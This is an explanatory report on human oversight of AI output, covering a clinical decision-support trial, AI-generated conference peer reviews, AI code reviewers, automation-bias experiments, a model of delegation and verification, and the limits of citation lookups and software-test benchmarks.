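Suppose AI cuts failures by a fifth at two clinics, from 1% to 0.8% at the first and from 4% to 3.2% at the second. The AI group has 1,000 patients at the first clinic and 3,000 at the second, and 104 of the 4,000 (2.6%) have a treatment failure. The comparison group has 3,000 at the first and 1,000 at the second, and only 70 (1.75%) have one. The AI group does worse overall because more of its patients are at the clinic with the higher failure rate. This is Simpson's paradox, and comparing patients within each clinic removes it. In the trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall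 average, so the 14 results are not independent. The adjusted figure is more reliable, although it is based on only 196 failures.

The notes did improve with AI Consult. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Measures that depend less on how a clinician writes a note showed no such gain. Among feverish patients, 42% received appropriate antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly differ either. Some of these subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

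Even if clinicians did make better decisions, the trial might not have detected any benefit to patients. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most people with a fever or a cough recover whether or not the clinician chose the best treatment. If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, by 13%, the rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Reliably detecting that drop would take about 85,000 patients, and more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate.

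Two weeks is also too short to see most of the harm from problems like untreated high blood pressure. What patients do after a visit may not reflect the quality of their care, either. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medication, perhaps because some patients were satisfied to get the medicine they expected.

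The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may have recently used AI Consult and kept the habits they learned from it.

### Sound advice that clinicians did not follow

A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, or 92% in total. It considered 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

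The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully only 195 times, so in at least 521 of the 716 cases they followed it partly or not at all. Much of the potential benefit was therefore lost to under-reliance. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and a newer one might detect more errors, but better advice will not help if clinicians do not act on it. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that the panel could not see, since a patient may say something that is not recorded in the notes.

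During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing. Penda could not determine whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet appearing reliably.

One possible reason people ignore good advice is alert fatigue, in which they pay less attention to warnings as the number grows, especially if many are false or trivial. This limits how sensitive a background checker can usefully be. Suppose a checker flags 60% of serious errors and clinicians correct 80% of those it flags, so that it prevents 48% of all serious errors. Lowering the threshold for flagging might raise the share flagged to 80%. But if the extra alerts led clinicians to correct only half of the flagged errors, the checker would prevent only 40%.

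Penda saw signs of fatigue while developing the tool. In one early design, acknowledging a red alert started a new check on the unfinished note, which could produce another red alert. In the end-of-study survey, some clinicians complained that the advice kept changing during a visit. One reported getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. At the end of the study, about a third of visits still had a first check that came back red.

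Neither study varied the number of alerts, so neither shows how much of the inaction was due to fatigue. Other causes were slow responses and the habit of writing notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. The fall in the left-in-red rate suggests that coaching can overcome some of the problem, but among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again towards the end of the study.

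Clinicians pressed to clear red alerts may follow wrong advice or tailor their notes to the model. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because clinicians were writing for one language model and being graded by another.

Responding to alerts can also take time. In the 2025 study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

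### An AI review for every conference paper

AI Consult stays in the background until something seems wrong. An AI system can instead comment on every piece of work and leave people to decide which comments matter. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) tried this at its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, which received more than 30,000 submissions. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received at least two human reviews and one labelled AI review. According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. Authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply to the AI reviews.

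Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, explain how the system produced a review. It first converted each paper into text that preserved the equations and tables, because the model often misread them in the original file. OpenAI's GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages:

- story, meaning the problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports it
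- presentation
- evaluations, meaning the experiments and comparisons, with the option of running code
- correctness of the equations, proofs and algorithms, again with the option of running code
- significance, with a web search for related published work

Each stage received the results of the earlier ones. The model then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. A second model checked the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and people inspected the ones it flagged. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Among 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews, the researchers found one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue.

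The conference surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversee decisions, and received 5,834 responses. Each response rated one review, human or AI, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They scored worse on the other three because respondents thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

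These scores measure preference, and people can prefer a review that is wrong. An author who believes a mistaken criticism will credit the review with finding an error. Taking part was optional, so people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they may judge reviews of their own papers more harshly. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and senior members did.

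Of the respondents, 54% considered the AI reviews useful and 20% did not, but only 14% of reviewers and senior members said an AI review had changed their view of the paper. About half (49%) agreed that the AI review had overlooked something a human would probably have caught, and 47% that it had found something a human would have struggled to find.

To measure accuracy more directly, Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 weaknesses in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system's reviews with those from a single prompt. Another model judged whether each review identified the planted weakness. Two people also checked whether a reviewer should raise each weakness in a sample of 35.

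| Type of weakness | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system | Sampled weaknesses that both people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

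Dividing the review into stages clearly helped, although combining the results lost some of their findings. The significance stage caught 53% of the significance weaknesses, but the final review included only 45%. The missed weaknesses may matter less than the 64% suggests, because both checkers considered nine of the 35 sampled weaknesses too minor to raise.

The benchmark does not measure false alarms, so a system could find many of the planted errors by listing every conceivable fault. Respondents did complain that the AI reviews were too long and dwelt on minor points. No human reviewers took the test, so it cannot show whether AI finds more errors than they do. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Respondents also complained that it misread content, including equations and tables, and had a shallow grasp of particular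 research fields.

At AAAI-26 people could ignore a bad AI review, but AI had more power at Agents4Science, a venue for papers written mainly by AI systems. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), three language models scored 253 submissions, and only the 79 with an average of at least 4 out of 6 went to human experts, who accepted 48. The experts could not accept a good paper that the models had scored too low.

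### AI code reviewers

AI code reviewers also comment on people's work without being asked. The software company Atlassian's internal reviewer produces more than 40,000 comments a month for over 4,000 engineers, according to *HalluJudge* (2026). On GitHub, where many projects keep their code, developers often reply to AI reviewers' comments or mark them as resolved, which leaves a public record.

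Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025. They used GPT-5.1 to classify developers' replies to 31,073 of CodeRabbit's comments, after checking the model's labels against their own on a sample. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

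In 42% of rejections, the comment was valid, but the developer had deliberately chosen a simpler solution or preferred a different style. The other 58% of rejected comments were invalid because they reported a problem that did not exist, repeated something the developer had already handled, or went beyond the purpose of the change. Invalid comments made up 32.7% of all comments, and those that reported nonexistent problems made up 24.4%. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page could keep loading results forever, but the server already prevented this.

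Developers can also be wrong, as arbitrators in the London screening study were when they overruled correct AI flags. The sample is also unusual because developers had replied to only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments on these projects. They may have fixed many problems without replying and ignored many poor comments. Acceptance was rising by about half a percentage point a month, so current tools may do better.

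Other studies report much higher uptake, largely because they measure it differently. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 projects, and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub.

| AI reviewer | Comments | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | Discussion marked as resolved | 72.9% |
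| Cursor | 6,778 | Discussion marked as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | Discussion marked as resolved | 54.8% |
| CodeRabbit | 31,073 | Reply accepting the comment | 36.4% |

The resolution rates in the table do not show that Copilot is twice as good as CodeRabbit, because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved after fixing the code, after deciding the comment is wrong, or just to tidy the page. Developers also accept some advice without marking the discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues found this in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions with developer replies that they read. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) reports an estimated resolution rate of about 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written best practices.

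A later change to a program can undo even a real fix. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a program that should reject any quantity of zero or less but accepts −3. Reformatting the code makes the reviewer's comment look outdated without fixing anything. The next change blocks negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later one fixes the fault completely, but then a change elsewhere in the program brings part of it back. Alenezi proposes attaching a test to each comment and rerunning it whenever the code it depends on changes. In artificial histories of small programs, tests written from the comments alone caught 88% of the faults that returned.

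Developers could also filter out some bad comments before anyone reads them, much as Penda raised the threshold for its alerts. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject. But a filter that learns from rejections will also hide valid criticism that developers do not want to hear.

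## People as the check on AI output

Most commonly, an AI system drafts the work and a person approves it. Penda's clinical officers, by contrast, did the whole job themselves, with AI Consult running in the background. Someone who approves a draft has less to do, but has to notice errors in work that already looks finished.

People can be good at catching errors in AI output. *For the record*, a 2026 review of automated clinical notes, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page.

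There are two main explanations for why reviewers approve errors. The psychological explanation is that seeing the AI system's answer changes what reviewers notice or believe. The economic explanation is that checking takes effort and someone else usually bears most of the loss when an error gets through, so a clear-headed reviewer may decide not to check. Training reviewers to resist bias will not help much if they have decided that checking is not worth their time.

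### Doctors given wrong advice

Several experiments have tested what professionals do when an AI system is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. A randomly chosen half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

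In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free advice from a large language model scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

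These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups scored the same on those cases, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from the flawed advice failing to help rather than doing harm. Other experiments do measure accuracy without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline.

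The problem persists with a newer model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a similar trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians. Cues about how accurate the advice was likely to be raised scores by 7.6 points.

### From simulated advice to a real product

In the best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

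When the AI's suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

The suggestions were simulated, and 12 errors in 40 is far more than a usable product would make. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used a commercial system from Lunit and the mistakes it actually made. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later they read the same cases with the system's marks while a camera tracked their eyes.

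The set included 14 cancers that the system had missed. Readers' median sensitivity on these fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. On 14 cases where the system had wrongly flagged a healthy woman, however, their median specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of those cases. Six of the ten readers marked a false alarm when they read the images unaided, but only two did after the system displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured them. A missing or weak flag can evidently make a reader less suspicious, which is dangerous when the woman has cancer.

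Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the AI output narrowed the readers' visual search. The eye-tracking data give only modest support for this. On the cancers the system missed, readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second with AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47), while their sensitivity fell by almost half. They seem to have looked at much the same images but judged them differently, like the students who uncovered the whole circuit board but missed the faults their robot partner had missed.

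In this pilot study, everyone read the cases unaided first, so other changes between the sessions could have affected the results. The system was also wrong on nearly half of the cases. Pesapane also points to a study published a week later in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists.

### Citations that make an error convincing

AI systems increasingly cite sources so that people can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors use those citations. The system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers a question. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then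 change their own answers.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended heavily on the citations.

| | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
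| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Trusting the citations was a reasonable policy. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one source, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But trusting the citations also meant accepting errors that came with a plausible source.

The last row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to read a source as supporting it. The physicians had worked out and recorded their own answers before they saw CORA's, so they were not avoiding the work of solving the problem, and they could not have anchored their first answers on CORA's.

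### How often wrong advice does harm

Experiments that include many AI errors show how people respond to wrong advice, but the harm in practice also depends on how often the system is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its error. These 12 were a tenth of the observations in which the system was wrong and 0.2% of all observations.

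Harm is more common where the task is harder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI by moving their own estimate across a 25% cut-off. They were right to do so 29 times and wrong 38 times. Such errors occurred in about 7% of assessments both with and without time pressure, but time pressure made them larger.

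These pathologists' estimates illustrate anchoring, in which people adjust their judgement towards a number or answer they have seen. Other psychological explanations have less direct support. *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had directly tested the common worry that fluent, confident text makes errors more persuasive. The rarity of errors may also play a part, since only about one in 44 of the predictions the lung pathologists saw was wrong.

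Repeated requests for confirmation can turn approval into a habit. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), one software developer said such requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *WAYPOINT* also cites evidence that as reviewers see more AI-written pull requests, they approve more of them and comment less. This could be fatigue or a justified response to good code.

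People are poor at noticing when their own checking has weakened. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident when they used the tool, but their confidence was unrelated to whether its suggestion was correct.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, examined 527 researchers' accounts of checking AI-written code. About 53% described running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% had another person review it. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

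### When checking is not worth the effort

Some reviewers skip checks on purpose. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed AI-written plans or limited the time they spent on them. Five had approved plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to check the finished code. One spent under five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. That is a sensible way to divide limited attention, though another practitioner said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes.

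Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice without assuming any bias. A worker can do a task alone or give it to an AI system and decide how hard to check the result. If the worker catches an error, they redo the task from scratch. Let a be the AI system's success rate, w the worker's own success rate, and f the share of AI errors the worker catches. If the worker delegates every task, the success rate is:

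a + (1 − a)·f·w

The first term covers tasks the system gets right. The second covers tasks it gets wrong, where the worker catches the error and then succeeds. Setting the total equal to w gives the share of errors the worker must catch to do as well as they would alone:

f = (w − a) / ((1 − a)·w)

In the main example, the AI system succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. To do as well with the system as alone, the worker must catch 0.10 / (0.35 × 0.75), or about 38%, of the system's errors.

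| Share of AI errors caught | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65.0% |
| 20% | 70.3% |
| 38% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 91.3% |

A person who checks AI output well does much better with the AI system than alone, but someone who checks it poorly does worse than they would alone. Even a perfect checker won't get every task right, because redoing a task can also fail.

The worker's decision also depends on who gains and loses. In the example, the worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14 points. The difference is 26 points for the organisation, which counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss to itself.

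When a worker cannot spot any of the system's errors, delegating lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 points on average (0.10 × 14). If doing the task themselves takes effort worth 2 points, delegating leaves them 0.6 points ahead. The organisation loses 2.6 points through the extra failures and saves only 0.6 in effort, so it ends up 2 points worse off. The worker understands the AI system correctly and delegates because they gain from it.

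### Why a better AI system can make results worse

In this model, for any given level of checking, delegating half the tasks brings exactly half the gain or loss of delegating all of them. The worker should therefore delegate every task if delegation brings a gain and none if it brings a loss. A small change, such as a slight improvement in the AI system, may make a worker near the threshold switch from delegating nothing to delegating everything. The switch is gradual if each further task is harder to hand over than the last.

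Suppose that, for the worker who cannot spot errors, doing the task takes effort worth only 1 point. With an AI system that succeeds 65% of the time, they would lose 1.4 points through extra failures by delegating, so they work alone and succeed 75% of the time. The organisation then installs a better system that succeeds 70% of the time. Delegating would now lose them only 0.7 points, less than the effort it saves, so they hand everything over and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

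A slightly better checker can cause the same problem. With the original system, the same effort of 1 point and the default values, a worker starts delegating once the level of checking that suits them catches about 35% of errors. This is just short of the 38% needed to keep the success rate at 75%, so the rate drops to about 74%. Further improvement in checking raises it above 75%.

These losses occur only while the AI system is less reliable than the worker. Once its success rate exceeds 75%, even delegating without checking produces better results than this worker would alone. Stronger models should therefore remove the problem for many tasks, although a system that is better on average may still be worse on particular kinds of case. Workers who overestimate the system delegate unwisely more often, which is one way the psychological and economic explanations can combine.

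The model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative, but Huang and colleagues also fitted it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% when using AI and 36.8% for the AI system alone. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with AI. If the clinician was checking AI output as the model assumes, they caught only 9.3% of its errors and would have needed to catch about 28% to match their accuracy without AI.

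But accuracy fell by only two cases out of 38. The fitted model also predicts that this clinician would do better without AI, so the exercise shows how to apply the formulas but does not test whether people behave this way.

Other evidence fits the economic account better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more when its output was harder to verify, as they would if they were weighing the effort of checking. That account cannot easily explain the physicians who abandoned their own correct answers after seeing CORA's, since they had already worked out those answers themselves. Social loafing can add to both problems if the reviewer regards the AI system as a colleague who has already checked.

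### Whether a person and an AI system together beat either alone

A person working with AI may do worse than the AI system alone if people sometimes accept bad advice and reject good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and expressed results as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

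Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the system was better (g = −0.54).

One of the experiments used the same design for different tasks. In each, the AI system was right 73% of the time.

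| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the arrangements they analysed, so the results are directly relevant to people approving AI output. Combinations of people and AI did worse on tasks that involved choosing between set options than on those that involved creating something.

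Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

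Only 171 of the results included a test of AI alone, so the second figure is based on far fewer results. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples at each stage. But recent medical trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI system gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors using AI did not clearly do better than the AI system alone.

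Human review can fail because people trust AI output too little, as well as because they accept too many wrong answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a radiology experiment in which AI predictions failed to raise average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. CORA's users made both mistakes. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, while the physicians were right in 82.6% of all their decisions with its help.

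The most direct challenge to the 2024 conclusion concerns how the experiments were set up. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind that conclusion and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Most of the others gave people a single session and no way to discover when the AI system was reliable.

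In experiments where the AI system explained its answers, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone when people got feedback (g = 0.30) and did clearly worse when they did not (g = −0.31). The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Still, a single session without feedback does not closely resemble a job someone does for years, though it may resemble jobs in which nobody tells reviewers which errors they approved.

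### The existing process as the comparison

An organisation considering adding AI to its staff's work may only want to know whether the new process beats its current one, not whether it beats AI alone. In the hotel-review task, people were right 69% of the time with AI and 55% without it. That is a large improvement for an organisation that now relies on people, even though AI alone would have reached 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people alone can be the right baseline where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

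The reply is correct but incomplete, because the existing process often involves more than one unaided person. In the MASAI trial it was two radiologists with arbitration, and in most offices it includes reference books, colleagues and software. An experiment that compares a doctor using AI with a doctor using nothing will overstate how much the AI system improves on existing practice.

The comparison with AI alone is also still useful after an organisation adopts the new process, because it shows whether the approval step is worth the time it takes. If reviewers turn 73% into 69%, they are spending time making the average result worse, but that alone does not justify removing them. An average counts every error equally, and a reviewer who overrules many good answers may still catch a rare error that would kill a patient. An organisation would need to count serious errors separately to see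 whether reviewers prevent them.

### What happens to reviewers' skills

A reviewer needs skill both to spot an error and to redo the task correctly. Suppose the worker in the model by Huang and colleagues initially catches 60% of the AI system's errors and succeeds on 75% of tasks alone. If mostly reviewing lowers both abilities by a fifth, the worker catches 48% of errors and succeeds on 60% of tasks alone. Their success rate with the AI system falls less, from about 81% to 75%, so much of the decline would be hard to see while the system was available.

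Experiments that measure performance only while people have AI cannot detect whether they lose skills, and Vaccaro and colleagues note in *AutoAnalysis* that their estimates do not settle this question. The best-known sign of a loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where experienced doctors had begun using AI that highlights possible growths. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall.

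Using AI can also harm learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave secondary-school pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had access. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this loss.

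Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from AI assistance, including in work that resembles approving drafts. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support agents who could use, edit or ignore suggested replies. During system outages, agents who had been using the system still handled conversations faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from the replies. At Penda, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer mistakes even before an alert appeared, although they did the whole task themselves rather than approving drafts.

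Whether skills grow or fade probably depends on how much of the thinking the person still does. Doctors also get no immediate sign when they miss a growth during a colonoscopy, while support agents can see whether a reply solved the customer's problem. None of these studies followed professionals for years after their main job became approving AI drafts.

Novices are a separate concern because they often learn by drafting. They are also more easily misled. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a radiography experiment in which correct AI feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points for participants overall and for students. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

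## Lookups, tests and proof checkers

Some layers of review apply a fixed rule and use no judgement, so they don't get tired, rely on colleagues or find a polished draft persuasive the way human reviewers do. A program can look up a citation in a database, compare a quotation with its source, run software tests or check a formal proof, but each of these checks covers only a narrow question.

| Layer | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves to people |
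|---|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | A case name and reference | A case with that name exists at that reference | Whether the case supports the claim and is still good law |
| Quotation match | A quotation and the text of its source | The words appear in the source | Whose words they are and what they mean in context |
| Software tests | A program, with inputs and expected results | The program gave the expected results on those inputs | Whether the tests cover what users need |
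| Proof checker | A formal statement and its proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement and its definitions say what their author meant |

### Citations and quotations

US lawyers cite a court decision by its place in a published series. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, 163 U.S. 537, starts on page 537 of volume 163 of the Supreme Court's reports. A lookup program takes the name and numbers from a brief, finds the case at that place in a database and compares the names. If a language model invented the case, the program will find either nothing or a different case. A real case can also fail the lookup because of a typing mistake or a gap in the database, so someone needs to check each failure.

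Passing a lookup shows only that the case exists. In *Plessy* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, but a brief that cited it as a ruling against segregation would still pass. The brief could even quote the words "Our Constitution is color-blind" and pass a quotation match, because they appear in the published report, in Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent. Neither check would reveal that the court turned against *Plessy* in 1954, when it outlawed segregation in public schools.

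Quotation matching can also pass a quotation that reverses its source's meaning. Writers use ellipses to mark words they have left out, so the program has to allow gaps. It would then match "The defendant is … liable" to a source that reads "The defendant is not liable".

Suppose an AI system drafts a set of briefs with 1,000 citations, inventing 20 cases and misdescribing 49 of the 980 real ones. A perfect lookup catches all 20 invented cases but none of the misdescriptions, so it finds 29% of the faulty citations. A lawyer who opens each case to confirm that it exists may also notice a misdescription. Automating the lookup may remove that chance, because the lawyer has less reason to open a case that the software has already confirmed. A lookup also helps only if it runs, and some lawyers have wrongly believed that their tool checked citations.

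### Software tests

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Like any other layer of checking, it can fail in two ways, by rejecting sound programs if it demands too much or by passing faulty ones if it demands too little.

OpenAI found many tests of the first kind in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a program's code and a description of a fault, and must write a repair that passes tests it cannot see. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each one, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws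 in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. One such problem came from a change that fixed three faults, all of which were tested even though the description covered only one.

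The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a model kept failing. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The flaws also favoured models that had seen the original repairs during training, because the repairs contained details that the descriptions left out. For example, one problem's hidden tests required an option that GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes while solving it.

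OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, some because weak tests let incomplete repairs pass. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. Even if they solved every sound task, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones.

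These rates may not apply to a company's own tests. Benchmark designers judge every possible solution with tests that developers wrote to check one specific change. In ordinary work, a developer can see why a test failed and correct the test if it is wrong. Weak tests are more dangerous in this setting because developers have no reason to investigate a pass.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

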